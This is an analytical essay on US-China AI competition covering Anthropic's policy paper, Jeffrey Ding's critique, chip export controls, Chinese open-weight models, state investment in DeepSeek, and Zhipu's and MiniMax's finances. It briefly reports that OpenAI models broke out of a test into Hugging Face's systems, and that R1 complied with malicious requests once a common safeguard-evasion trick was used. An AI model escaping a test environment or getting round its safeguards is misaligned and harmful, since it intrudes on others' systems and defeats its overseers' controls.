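Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published on 14 May, is a much fuller version of the company's case. It describes two possible worlds in 2028. By then the company expects there to be transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape economies and the balance of military power in the following years.

In the good scenario, Washington tightens its controls, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and pulling further ahead. When American companies make a large advance in 2028, China doesn't match it until 2029 or 2030. Chinese companies sell AI only to a narrow group of autocracies, and the United States can use its lead as leverage in talks with Beijing. In the bad scenario, Washington leaves the loopholes open or loosens the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China puts them to use faster in its economy,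 its army and its hacking units. Huawei and Alibaba build cheap data centres across poorer countries. China can gain the upper hand with slightly weaker models because it makes better use of them.

Anthropic thinks the word "race" misleads people into expecting a finish line. Like Aschenbrenner, it fears a dictatorship that no longer needs human enforcers. It also expects that a government with a new military capability could field it "in weeks, not years".

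Anthropic also claims that a long American lead would make AI safer, because close competition from Chinese laboratories would press American companies to release models before testing them properly and make governments afraid to regulate. It adds that such a lead would give Washington more influence over Chinese safety practices. As evidence, it says that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of the previous year. US government testers found that a version of R1 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when they used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models.

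These figures are a good reason to prefer American models at the frontier to Chinese ones, but they provide little evidence about whether a longer lead would make American companies more careful. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of a race, a lead helps only if the leader uses it to take precautions. In Anthropic's good scenario, several American companies at the frontier make ever larger advances, but the scenario doesn't explain how much of the two years they would give up for safety or why they would stop racing each other.

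Anthropic makes three requests:

1. Close the gaps in chip controls. These include smuggling, sales of chipmaking equipment, and data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent American chips that they couldn't legally buy. The House passed a bill against such rentals by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it when Anthropic wrote.
2. Stop Chinese companies from distilling American models. Congress could make clear that the practice is illegal, and American laboratories could share information about it.
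3. Promote American AI abroad.

The second request would protect Anthropic's products from cheaper imitations, and the third would help sell them. None of the three places a new duty on American developers, although Anthropic has asked for such duties elsewhere. Its *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, for instance, called for transparency standards.

### Ding's seven objections

About two weeks later Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticized the paper in his newsletter, ChinAI. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares Anthropic to a church and identifies seven assumptions that Ding thinks the company takes on faith.

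The first assumption is that transformative AI is about two years away, so only decisions made now will matter. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said in January 2025 that it would come in 2026 or 2027, and Ding jokes that it has been two years away for as long as he has worked in the field. The joke fairly criticizes the exact date, but a delay of a year or so is small, and the joke soon looked dated. That summer, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, OpenAI credited an unreleased model with research leaps on ten major open problems in mathematics and related fields.

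Ding's second objection is the strongest, because it holds even if AI improves as fast as Anthropic expects. He doubts that armies and economies can absorb a new capability in weeks. His research on more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies found that they took decades to spread. Electricity changed armies mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than new weapons. When three OpenAI engineers tried to build a product without writing any code by hand, they had to redesign their jobs and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor code. If AI takes ten years to affect national power, chip controls look worse, because China would have that time to build its own chips. One reader replied that Ding barely considers AI that rapidly improves itself, which past technologies could not do. That is a real gap in an argument from history, though even a very capable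 AI would have to deal with procurement offices and people who don't want to change how they work.

The third assumption is that if Chinese models are nearly as good as American ones, China will be better at using them. Ding answers that Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate and that China's army lags well behind America's in sharing technology with civilian industry. If that pattern holds for AI, Anthropic's bad scenario is much less serious than it looks.

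He also rejects the idea that there are only two futures, one with democratic AI and one with authoritarian AI. American and Chinese AI are already mixed. Perplexity, an American search company, offers its subscribers a model from Moonshot and used to offer a version of R1 retrained to remove the censorship. Chinese software might not make other countries authoritarian, just as the internet did not make China democratic.

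Ding puts his remaining three objections in footnotes. Anthropic says that if a Chinese laboratory had built something like Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software flaws on its own, the Communist Party would have had it first. Ding concedes that this argument has some merit, since Chinese rules require companies to report certain flaws to the government, but he finds the rules vague about who must report what. He doesn't really dispute that Chinese companies distil American models, but he argues that a broad ban could hurt American developers too, and that Anthropic, which paid $1.5 billion to settle claims about pirated books, is badly placed to complain. The settlement has no bearing on whether Chinese companies depend on distillation.

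Finally, Ding is not convinced that a large American lead makes AI safer, and he cites Armstrong and colleagues' model in support. But the passage he quotes is about adding teams to a race, not about how far ahead the leader is. On the size of the lead, the model supports Anthropic's position, since in its simplest version a longer lead allows more safety. Ding's better point is that tighter chip controls would make China less willing to cooperate, and in the same model, extra hostility can cancel out the benefit of a longer lead.

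### Selling chips to China

Anthropic and Nvidia both say that America should lead the world in AI, but Anthropic concludes that America should keep its best chips from China, while Nvidia wants to sell them there. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said in September 2025 that selling the chips was "mortgaging our future as a country", according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). Transformer reports that Nvidia has called the export controls "misguided" and says that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world".

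Part of this is the familiar disagreement over whether the prize is market share or a lead at the frontier, and part is a factual dispute over whether selling chips to China would slow its efforts to make its own. Phenomenal World (2025) judged the Biden-era controls at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Anthropic, like Sullivan, answers that Beijing was spending heavily on chips before the controls. It also cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's push for self-sufficiency.

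If that executive is right, Nvidia's case is weak, because China would use American chips now and still replace them later. But one executive's word is limited evidence, and a Chinese buyer who wants American chips has a strong incentive to say that buying them won't hurt Beijing's plans.

Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia would earn a great deal from selling chips in China. Anthropic sells no chips and competes with the companies that would buy them, and chips that don't go to China may go to American customers instead. In 2025 the Trump administration also gained a financial reason to approve sales to China, because it planned to take 15 percent of the revenue that Nvidia and its rival AMD made from them.

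### The split over Chinese open-weight models

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model at the time, and published its parameters on 27 July. K3 came close to the best American models on many tests and cost a third to a half as much to use, according to *Kimi正式开源* (2026), from the Chinese business site 36Kr. American companies including DoorDash and Coinbase were already using K3 or its predecessor for some work. Stan's *White House* (2026) reported that a White House official said Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips and distilled American models to build K3, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. People in Silicon Valley began to argue about whether America should ban Chinese open models altogether.

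Huang said it should not. On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published a letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". The signatories argued that open models are cheaper, keep customers from depending on one supplier and let outside researchers look for flaws. They defended distillation as a normal technique and wanted narrow rules against its abuse. They also asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power and to invest in open data, according to InternetUA's *Після успіху китайської Kimi K3 техногіганти закликали США підтримати відкриті ШІ-моделі* (2026). OpenAI and Google signed later.

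Anthropic refused to sign. On 27 July Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips and distillation, but did not call for a blanket ban on open models. Anthropic worries that anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model.

The other side had a good example from that month. OpenAI's closed models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that runs a site where developers share models. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with closed commercial models, but restrictions on those models hindered the work. It brought the attack under control with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The case shows that open models can help defenders, but not whether they help defenders more than attackers, who can download them too.

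Commercial interest explains most, but not all, of the line-up. Huang said openly that free AI is good for chips and data centres, according to ifanr's *一个中国开源模型，引发整个硅谷科技巨头地震* (2026). Microsoft rents out data centres, and Anthropic sells closed models that K3 undercuts. But OpenAI also sells closed models, and it signed. One explanation is that signing required little. Neither OpenAI nor Google joined an alliance that Nvidia started a few days later, whose members contributed models, data and security tools.

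### What self-interest can show

Amadori and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who has written several critiques of the race framing. He calls the story of a race for global dominance largely "a fiction" and adds that many of its promoters "stand to benefit from it directly". His later study with Liu, Hashim and Snell, *When the chips are down*, traces how the industry used the story to promote export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Much of Transformer's history draws on this work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares the lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and a narrow interest exaggerated a foreign threat.

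All this is a reason to give company warnings little weight, but not to believe the opposite. If Altman would have told officials about a Chinese Manhattan Project whether or not one existed, hearing it from him should leave you about as sure as you were before. Evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as budgets, chip purchases and what Chinese officials tell one another. Critics of the companies need such evidence too, because showing that a claim is convenient doesn't show that it is false.

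A statement deserves more trust when it goes against the speaker's interest. Lisa Su, who runs AMD and would profit from selling more chips to China, said in September 2025 that her most advanced chips "should be export controlled". Anthropic's call for mandatory testing would cost Anthropic money, although a large company can bear that cost more easily than a small competitor. A claim is also more credible when companies with opposite interests both assume it. Chinese developers probably do want American chips badly, since Nvidia wants to sell to China, Anthropic wants to stop those sales, and neither position would make sense otherwise.

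Even firm proof that China was racing wouldn't settle most of these requests. Congress would still have to decide whether to believe Nvidia or Anthropic about chip sales, and OpenAI would need relief from state laws only if those laws would slow American companies enough to matter.

Soon after Leopold Aschenbrenner published his essay on why the free world must win, he started a hedge fund that now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. Starting the fund suggests that he believes what he wrote about the coming boom in AI. But it is not much evidence that he believes in a race with China, because the fund mostly buys shares in energy companies, chipmakers and data centres, which will pay off if Americans keep building, whether or not China is racing them.

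## What Chinese state backing consists of

In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek was "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled". These claims need separate evidence, because China's government funds some companies that it doesn't run and gives orders to some that it has never funded.

The Chinese state supports AI companies through investment funds, share purchases, tax relief, cheap computing power and electricity, research grants and government contracts. The amounts range from a $75,000 prize to a $138 billion fund, and much of the largest funding goes to chips, robots and other hardware rather than to companies that train AI models.

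### Guidance funds and the chip fund

A government guidance fund is an investment fund that a ministry, province or city sets up with public money to draw private money into industries it favours. Many of these funds put money into smaller funds, whose managers raise more from other investors and choose which start-ups to buy shares in.

In January 2026, Shanghai's three main industry funds chose 17 smaller funds to back, six of them for AI. The city's funds plan to contribute 4.71 billion yuan ($677 million), about a fifth of the smaller funds' planned total of 22.89 billion yuan, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026). Counting the full 22.89 billion as state spending could overstate it almost fivefold, though some of the other investors may also be state bodies.

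National totals can include unmet targets and money for industries other than AI. Scanlon (2025) reports in *Beyond DeepSeek* that China had more than 2,100 guidance funds by 2022, with a combined target of $1.86 trillion, but that many fall short of their targets. Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* estimates that government venture funds channelled $912 billion into strategic industries over a decade. That money came from taxes, land sales and state-owned partners, and AI was only one of the industries that received it. Chan (2026) told Congress that a newer national fund, worth $138 billion, has robotics as a key target.

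In return, governments get shares that may gain value and, they hope, a local industry. Officials also have a personal reason to spend. Cheng and Lim (2025) explain in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path* that the Communist Party judges local officials partly on economic growth and technological upgrading, so a mayor who attracts an AI company may improve his chances of promotion. This helps explain why provinces compete for the same companies.

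It is unclear whether the money goes to the right places. Government funds invest even in poorer regions, while private funds cluster on the rich coast. Stanford SCCEI found that the companies government funds back have usually produced less software than those private funds choose. These companies grow faster after the investment, which is evidence in the funds' favor, but a company that starts with very little software can grow quickly without ever becoming important.

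The best-known state fund, the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund (usually called the Big Fund), mainly finances chipmakers. Its third phase, which began in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) from 19 state bodies, including the Ministry of Finance and six large state-owned banks, according to Zhang (2025).

The third phase then put 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) into a new national AI fund. The industry and finance ministries set up the fund together (Ma and Tan, 2025, *China sets up 60b yuan national AI fund to accelerate tech innovation*). It is meant to invest in early-stage projects (The Star, 2025, *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects*). Global Times' *China sets up 60 billion yuan investment fund to accelerate AI innovations* (2025) reported its registration on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, so the fund can't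 have been a reaction to that model's success.

### Tax relief, computing power and grants

By December 2023 Zhejiang's provincial authorities had recognised DeepSeek as a "national high-tech enterprise". This status brings lower taxes, subsidies and research grants, but Scanlon gives no figure for what it was worth to DeepSeek. Lower taxes help only profitable companies, and DeepSeek was then a young research laboratory that was not trying to earn money quickly.

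Provinces also give AI companies computing vouchers, which cover part of the cost of renting computing power. At least 17 provinces, including Zhejiang, have promised vouchers of up to about $300,000 per company. That amount would buy about a dozen Nvidia H100 chips at the price Anthropic cited to the White House in 2025. It could support a small start-up for a while, but it wouldn't pay for training a frontier model.

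Shenzhen has set aside up to 500 million yuan ($69 million) a year for research and training AI models, and another 200 million to get businesses to use AI, according to Cheng and Lim. Guizhou, a poor province with a cool climate and plenty of hydropower, offers cheap electricity and land to companies that build data centres there. Tencent, which makes the messaging app WeChat, and Alibaba's cloud business have both set up there. Scanlon writes that Beijing has spent more than $6 billion on computing hubs in the western provinces.

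None of this solves the companies' main problem, which is getting good chips. Subsidies like Guizhou's don't let them legally buy Nvidia's best ones. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a July 2024 interview that "money has never been the problem" and that the problem was the bans on chip shipments. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* finds that American chip restrictions keep China's total AI computing power far below America's.

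Research grants go mostly to universities and laboratories. One national programme has given out $3 billion, and its second-largest recipient is Zhejiang University, where Liang studied. Companies benefit indirectly when they hire the graduates, but they can also win money themselves. In 2018 a start-up called iDeepWise won a national AI competition and received more than $75,000 in prizes and $3 million in research subsidies. The publicity may have been worth more than the prize, since Huawei's venture capital arm then invested in the company.

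### Government contracts

Chinese governments are also large customers. Police forces buy facial recognition, provinces rent cloud computing, and Hangzhou works with local AI companies on a system that manages its traffic. These contracts give the suppliers reliable income.

Government contracts may also give suppliers data, which would be worth much more than the payments. Earlier research by the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues found that companies with public security contracts went on to innovate more in both commercial and government products. The researchers attributed this to the companies' access to government surveillance data, which they could use to improve their software.

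Cheng and Lim read some of the contracts. When the facial recognition company Yitu supplied the railway police in Nanjing, it had to hand over the source code it wrote for them, return all their data and delete its own copies. Huawei's contract to run cloud services for Sichuan province imposes a penalty of 30 percent of the contract's value if the company keeps any of the data. Cheng and Lim think suppliers innovate more because the government pays them to build new products to order.

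That is plausible, but there are only two contracts, and they show what the companies promised to do, which may differ from what they did. Cheng and Lim accept that there may also be undisclosed informal arrangements. Still, their evidence makes it harder to assume that Chinese AI companies can freely use police databases. Both contracts also concern older parts of the industry, cameras and cloud services, and reveal little about the companies that now build frontier models.

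### What the state owns

Cheng and Lim, legal scholars in Hong Kong and Singapore, study the Chinese state as an investor, regulator and buyer. They drew on company constitutions, annual reports, procurement contracts and policy documents, along with a few interviews. To measure state ownership, they looked at 15 companies that the science ministry had named as national AI champions between 2017 and 2019, including Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and Alibaba's cloud business.

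As of December 2024, the state's average stake in these companies was 6.17 percent. It owned no stake in ten of the 15. The largest stake was 41.6 percent, in Hikvision, which makes surveillance cameras. Cheng and Lim conclude that the state usually holds a minority stake, if it holds any, and leaves the founders to run the business.

The paper's count of the exceptions is inconsistent. It lists three companies as controlled by state shareholders, but elsewhere describes the state as a non-controlling shareholder in two of them. This doesn't affect the result for the other twelve. A more serious problem is that the ministry chose its champions too early to include DeepSeek or Moonshot, the companies that alarm Washington today.

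A small stake can also give the state a lot of influence. China Mobile, a state-owned phone company, bought a stake in the speech recognition company iFlytek and received a seat on its board and another on its strategy committee. A fund under China's internet regulator holds "golden shares" in subsidiaries of Tencent and Alibaba. Golden shares are often only about 1 percent of a company, but they can come with a veto over investments and the choice of executives.

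The founders of Tencent, Baidu and JD.com, a large online retailer, have also had personal ties to the state through seats in China's national legislature or its main political advisory body. These seats give the Party a way to influence the founders, but the founders also use them to lobby. Baidu's Robin Li, for example, has pushed for rules that would help his company's driverless cars.

Government-linked investors took part in more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025, compared with fewer than 10 per year before 2018. Fortune reported these figures in May 2026, citing PitchBook, a company that tracks investments.

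This is a count of deals, not of the money invested. A funding round in which a state fund supplies 2 percent of the money counts as much as one the state funds entirely. The count also depends heavily on which investors PitchBook treats as government-linked, which Fortune doesn't explain. Because the Chinese state owns banks, brokerages and phone companies, a broad definition would include a great many deals.

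Over the same period private investors may have become more cautious. Chinese AI deals have totaled about $10 billion to $11 billion a year since 2024, less than half the $23.3 billion of 2021. State investors' share would therefore have grown even if their spending had stayed the same. PitchBook analyst Kaidi Gao says the state knows it can't really match Nvidia and the other AI giants, so it invests where it can help most easily, such as in chips, computing infrastructure and hardware.

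### DeepSeek's investors

DeepSeek is a useful test of these claims because in about half a year it went from having no outside investors to having many, several of them state-owned.

DeepSeek began inside High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund, which used AI to trade shares. Scanlon writes that a government crackdown on speculative investment in 2021 forced High-Flyer to turn to AI research. High-Flyer also secured 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips that year, before the US government restricted their sale. DeepSeek became a separate company in July 2023. Company records showed High-Flyer owning 66 percent of it and Liang 34 percent, according to *DeepSeek首轮融资超500亿 创中国AI融资纪录* (2026), a Chinese news report.

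R1 came from DeepSeek, a company with no state shareholders. Scanlon still calls DeepSeek's success the product of a state-backed strategy, but most of her evidence is about help that was available to companies like DeepSeek. The tax status is the only benefit she shows DeepSeek itself receiving. Many people in the Chinese industry instead said DeepSeek succeeded with R1 because no outside investor was pressing it to make money.

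In May 2026 Fortune reported that DeepSeek had taken its first outside investment and that "the check came from the Chinese government". According to Fortune, the Big Fund was leading a round of up to $7.35 billion.

DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in the round, which closed in June, The Information reported. Liang, the founder, led it with 20 billion yuan. Tencent put in 10 billion, and CATL, which makes batteries for electric cars, put in 5 billion. The state was a minor investor through the national AI fund, which put in 1 billion yuan, or about 2 percent of the total. Fortune was right about the round's size and wrong about who was leading it, but its report had some basis, because nearly all of the AI fund's capital came from the Big Fund.

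The AI fund got better terms than DeepSeek's other outside investors. They had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, give up their votes and promise not to sell for five years. The fund bought its shares in DeepSeek directly, kept its votes and can sell at any time. It invested a tenth as much as Tencent, which got the worse terms, so its bargaining power clearly didn't come from the size of its investment. Its stake is still too small to outvote Liang, since it was at most about 0.3 percent of the company at DeepSeek's valuation of more than $50 billion. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the deal secured Liang's control of DeepSeek.

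A second round followed in October, and this time the state was a major investor. DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. Eastmoney's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which relays the details, gives the total as 105.5 billion yuan and the state's share as about 27 percent. The AI fund again put in 1 billion yuan. Most of the other state money came from companies such as China Mobile, China Telecom, the insurer China Life and the brokerage Citic Securities. Across both rounds, state investors supplied nearly 30 billion yuan, about 19 percent of the total.

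Official records support this account. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) found that China Mobile and a Citic Securities entity had each contributed about 7.7 percent of the round, or roughly 8 billion yuan apiece. The partnership that holds the new investors' shares owns 17.3 percent of DeepSeek. If state investors' share of the partnership matches their share of the money raised, they now own about 5 percent of the company.

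The real figure could be somewhat higher, depending on which investors count as part of the state. For example, Eastmoney classes the chipmaker SMIC as an industrial investor, although the Big Fund finances China's biggest chipmakers.

Calling all of this a subsidy is a stretch. China Mobile got shares for its money, in a round that valued DeepSeek at 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion), and Tencent and CATL invested more. DeepSeek probably didn't need the state's money to reach its first target of 50 billion yuan, since the other investors put in about 77 billion. It doubled the target partly because Nvidia's best chips kept getting more expensive and partly because of fears that the AI boom was a bubble. State investors made it easier to raise the larger sum.

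OpenAI's description of DeepSeek was therefore mostly wrong about the company's funding at the time. It is more accurate now, though a stake of about 5 percent doesn't give its holder control of the company.

### Power over companies the state doesn't own

The Chinese government can give a company orders without owning shares in it. In late April 2026, China's top economic planning agency quietly told three AI developers, Moonshot, ByteDance and StepFun, not to accept American capital without the government's permission. Moonshot was then raising $1 billion, according to Fortune, and would have needed that permission to take money from American investors.

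The reason was apparently Meta's $2 billion purchase in 2025 of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders that makes AI agents. The sale reportedly alarmed officials in Beijing, who then tightened control over companies they considered strategically important.

This is better evidence of state power than anything in the shareholder records, and it shows the limits of Cheng and Lim's figure of 6.17 percent. A government that can decide who may invest in a private company has a lot of power over it, even if it owns no shares. Cheng and Lim would probably agree, since they argue that managers adjust their plans to what they think officials want, often without instruction.

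But a government that can block investment in a company does not necessarily run it. Washington has barred American investors from backing Chinese AI and chip companies since January 2025. It can also stop American companies from selling their own products. Rhodium Group describes how export controls shut off Anthropic's Fable 5 model for all users within days of its launch in 2026, yet few people would conclude that the US government runs Anthropic. Showing that Beijing runs Moonshot or DeepSeek would require evidence that officials decide which models these companies train and what they train them for.

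The restrictions on both sides also make state money more important. A Chinese company that can't easily raise money from Americans has to raise more at home, where many of the largest investors are state-owned. American policy may therefore be partly responsible for the growing state role that American officials object to.

### How the sums compare

Comparisons of American and Chinese spending often mix public with private money, or AI spending with spending on all advanced industries. The table separates public and private money. Both private figures come from Chan.

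| | Public money | Private money |
|---|---|---|
| **China** | National AI fund: $8.2 billion in total. Third phase of the chip fund: about $47 billion in total | Alibaba: more than $53 billion over three years |
| **United States** | CHIPS Act of 2022: $39 billion for chip factories. Pentagon's budget request for AI: $1.8 billion for 2024 | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft: $650 billion in 2026 alone |

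Four American companies plan to spend by far the most each year, and their plans have grown since Chan testified in April 2026. At $650 billion a year, they would spend the equivalent of China's entire national AI fund in under five days. Alibaba plans to spend about $18 billion a year, while the four American companies average more than $160 billion each. Even the $912 billion from Chinese government venture funds amounts to about $91 billion a year, spread over many industries.

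These comparisons have some weaknesses. Land, labour and electricity are often cheaper in China, so a dollar buys more there, though not when it is spent on Nvidia chips. The table also leaves out cheap loans. Scanlon reports that in January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China pledged 1 trillion yuan ($137 billion) over five years to companies in the AI supply chain. Banks usually expect repayment, and even if the whole pledge were a gift, it would come to about $27 billion a year.

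Public support for chips looks much more even between the two countries. The third phase of the Big Fund is only somewhat larger than the factory grants in the CHIPS Act, though China also has the fund's two earlier phases and a lot of local money. The US government has also begun to buy shares in companies, including the chipmaker Intel. Cheng and Lim point out that Apple and Google built their businesses on microelectronics and internet research funded by the US government. American AI companies have plenty of state backing too, though much of it came before they were founded.

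Chinese developers therefore can't outspend American ones even with the state's help, at least on these figures. A stronger worry is that the Chinese state will keep paying after private investors lose patience. There is some support for this, since government-linked investors joined more deals in 2025 than ever while the total value of Chinese AI deals stayed far below its 2021 peak. But DeepSeek's first funding round doesn't fit this pattern well. Tencent and the other private investors promised to hold their shares for five years, while the national AI fund, which an official had described as "national-level patient capital", according to Zhang, kept the right to sell.

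## What Chinese AI companies are rewarded and punished for

The Chinese state owns little of DeepSeek, and nobody has shown that officials choose which models it trains. Like its competitors, it has to worry about customers, rivals' prices, chip supply and losing researchers. It also has to obey strict rules about what a chatbot may say.

The clearest view of these pressures comes from the finances that Zhipu and MiniMax had to disclose to list their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax is a Shanghai start-up that makes language models, a video generator and an AI companion app. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* calls the two companies the first in the world to go public with AI as their whole business.

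### Growing sales and large losses

The figures below come from Zhipu's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* and MiniMax's announcement for the same period. Zhipu's figures are converted from yuan at 6.72 to the dollar.

| First half of 2026 | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $142 million | $117 million |
| Growth in revenue over a year | 400% | 283% |
| Revenue minus the cost of providing the service | $37 million | $21 million |
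| Research and development | $317 million | $297 million |
| Adjusted loss | $292 million | $293 million |
| Adjusted loss a year earlier | $261 million | $139 million |

MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) shows a loss of $1.87 billion on revenue of $79 million, but an adjusted loss of $251 million. The adjusted loss leaves out items such as shares given to staff and changes in the value of investors' preferred shares, and those changes can make the headline figures look alarming.

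Even by the more favorable measure, both companies are far from profitable. Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026) reports that Zhipu's gross profit rose by about 160 million yuan over the year, while its research spending rose by about 540 million. But its adjusted loss per yuan of revenue fell from 9.2 yuan to 2.1. Sales have since sped up. Zhipu's managers put annual revenue at $1.6 billion by multiplying August's sales by twelve. That implies sales of about $130 million that month, nearly as much as in the previous half-year. J.P. Morgan's analysts expect an adjusted profit by 2028, according to Mo and Baptista's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows*.

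Shareholders have rewarded this growth with a high but volatile share price. Zhipu sold its shares at HK$116 in January. They reached HK$2,980 in June and fell to HK$1,195 by the end of August, which still valued the company at about $71 billion. With that valuation and its losses, Zhipu has to keep finding new customers.

Governments are becoming less important among those customers. Public bodies usually want a model installed on their own machines. According to ChinaTalk's reading of Zhipu's prospectus, telecoms companies, most of them state-owned, and other public-sector clients accounted for 43 percent of the company's revenue from such installations in the first nine months of 2025. But installations fell from 85 percent of Zhipu's total revenue in the first half of 2025 to 13.5 percent a year later. Nearly all the rest now comes from people and companies that pay to use its models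 over the internet, mostly to write software.

### Prices at home and customers abroad

Selling access to a model is hard when a rival can offer something similar for less. DeepSeek first set a high price for its V4 model because it feared too much demand, then cut the price to a quarter of that. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that staff cheered the cut and competitors surely did not. The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* reports that Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot have been cutting prices too.

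Zhipu has tried to escape the price war. In its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* it said the market was moving on from a "blind price war", and in February 2026 it raised the price of its coding subscription by 30 percent. By the end of August its average price for use over the internet had roughly doubled since the start of the year, while use had grown more than fortyfold. But in August it also released a model that it says beats GLM-5.2 at a tenth of the price.

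Zhipu's chairman, Liu Debing, said on the company's results call that the price of any given level of ability keeps falling, but a model that can do a new kind of task can still sell for a good price, according to Yicai. He added that rivals soon match a lead on any one ranking. If he is right, a Chinese developer that stopped improving its models would lose its income within months, whether or not the Chinese government cared about an AI race.

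Ordinary users pay very little. By September 2025 more than 212 million people or devices had used MiniMax's apps, but its prospectus reports only 1.8 million paying users in the first nine months of that year. They spent an average of $15 each, or $5 for those who paid for the companion app. Many of them live outside China, so these figures don't prove that Chinese people are unusually unwilling to pay for software.

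MiniMax earned 61 percent of its revenue outside mainland China in the first half of 2026, which suggests that the home market is still difficult. But its mainland revenue had grown more than fivefold in a year, while revenue from everywhere else had grown a little more than threefold. Chinese customers may be becoming less reluctant to pay, at least for software that writes code.

### Scarce chips and restless researchers

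These companies spend most of their research money on computing. The share is about 70 percent at Zhipu, according to China Innovation Watch. MiniMax has no training clusters of its own and rents all its computing from cloud companies in China and Singapore.

Chinese AI companies can't buy as much compute as they want, even when they have the money. Zhipu told shareholders that demand for computing power had outstripped supply since February 2026. The shortage helps explain how Zhipu could double its prices during a price war. Liang said that DeepSeek's models are as large as its chips allow, and that he still expects larger models to be better.

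Because hardware is scarce, companies that get more out of what they have are rewarded. Zhipu made GLM-5.3 by training the underlying model of GLM-5.2 for another month on long tasks. On the company's own coding test, the share of tasks the model finished rose by more than half. Chan told Congress that American laboratories also work on efficiency, but that it is much more central to research at Chinese ones, largely out of necessity.

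Scarcity also pushes companies towards Chinese chips. Zhipu says it now runs its finished models for customers on a cluster of more than 100,000 of them, and has cut the cost of producing each unit of text by 80 percent since January. The main obstacle was the chips' small memory, which engineers needed a specially written system to get round. Zhipu doesn't claim to have trained its best models on Chinese chips, which would be a bigger achievement.

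Researchers are scarce as well. MiniMax spent $69 million on its 568 employees in six months, almost twice as much as a year before, and it advertises in its prospectus that its core researchers came from companies including Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek. According to *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of a meeting with investors, Liang told them that keeping his team together was the one thing he couldn't compromise on, and that DeepSeek's new funding had greatly reduced the risk of losing it.

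Officials may be restricting travel to keep talent in the country. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in a Stanford brief on China's open-weight models, mention reports that some DeepSeek executives cannot travel freely. They contrast this with the honour the company received after its V3 model drew attention, when Premier Li Qiang invited Liang to a high-level symposium.

### Why many companies give their models away

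Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights under licences that let almost anyone use them commercially. They do this despite heavy pressure to earn money, for several reasons that don't all apply to every company.

One benefit of releasing models for download is wider reach. An American bank that would never send customers' data to a server in China can download a Chinese model and run it on its own machines. Chan notes that Airbnb's customer service software relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 percent of all downloads from Hugging Face, slightly ahead of American developers at 15.8 percent, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, but nobody can directly count the use of models that people run on their own computers.

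Publishing also earns researchers credibility abroad, and once a few good models are free, other companies struggle to charge for similar ones. Robin Li of Baidu had been among China's loudest defenders of closed models, but in June 2025 Baidu published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models.

The companies hope to earn money later from other sources. Alibaba hopes that people who like Qwen will pay for Alibaba's cloud services, and Singapore's national AI programme has already chosen Qwen as the basis for its main language model. DeepSeek, which has no large cloud business, has reportedly helped public bodies in China install its models on their own machines, and at least 72 local government agencies had adopted versions of them by March 2025. Meinhardt and colleagues think it is still uncertain whether these strategies will make much money.

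Liang told investors that DeepSeek publishes openly because doing so gives its staff a sense of achievement and holds the company together. He isn't afraid of other companies running DeepSeek's models, because small ones lack the resources for frontier research and large ones struggle to organise it. He called openness the "sweet point" for a company of DeepSeek's size. The chip shortage probably makes openness easier too, since a developer that can't serve all its customers loses less when some of them go elsewhere.

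The government encourages companies to release open models, mostly by praising open technology and creating the conditions for it rather than by paying developers to publish. Meinhardt and colleagues think a serious accident or a security threat might lead Beijing to restrict open models quickly.

Other companies keep their best models closed. Alibaba publishes many Qwen models but did not release the weights of its flagship, Qwen3-Max, and ByteDance withholds its main Doubao models. If a company with a large cloud business or a huge app gave away its best model, rivals could use it to compete for the same customers. Zhipu publishes its weights, but it told investors in its prospectus that closed models would lead in commercial uses while open ones drove technical progress.

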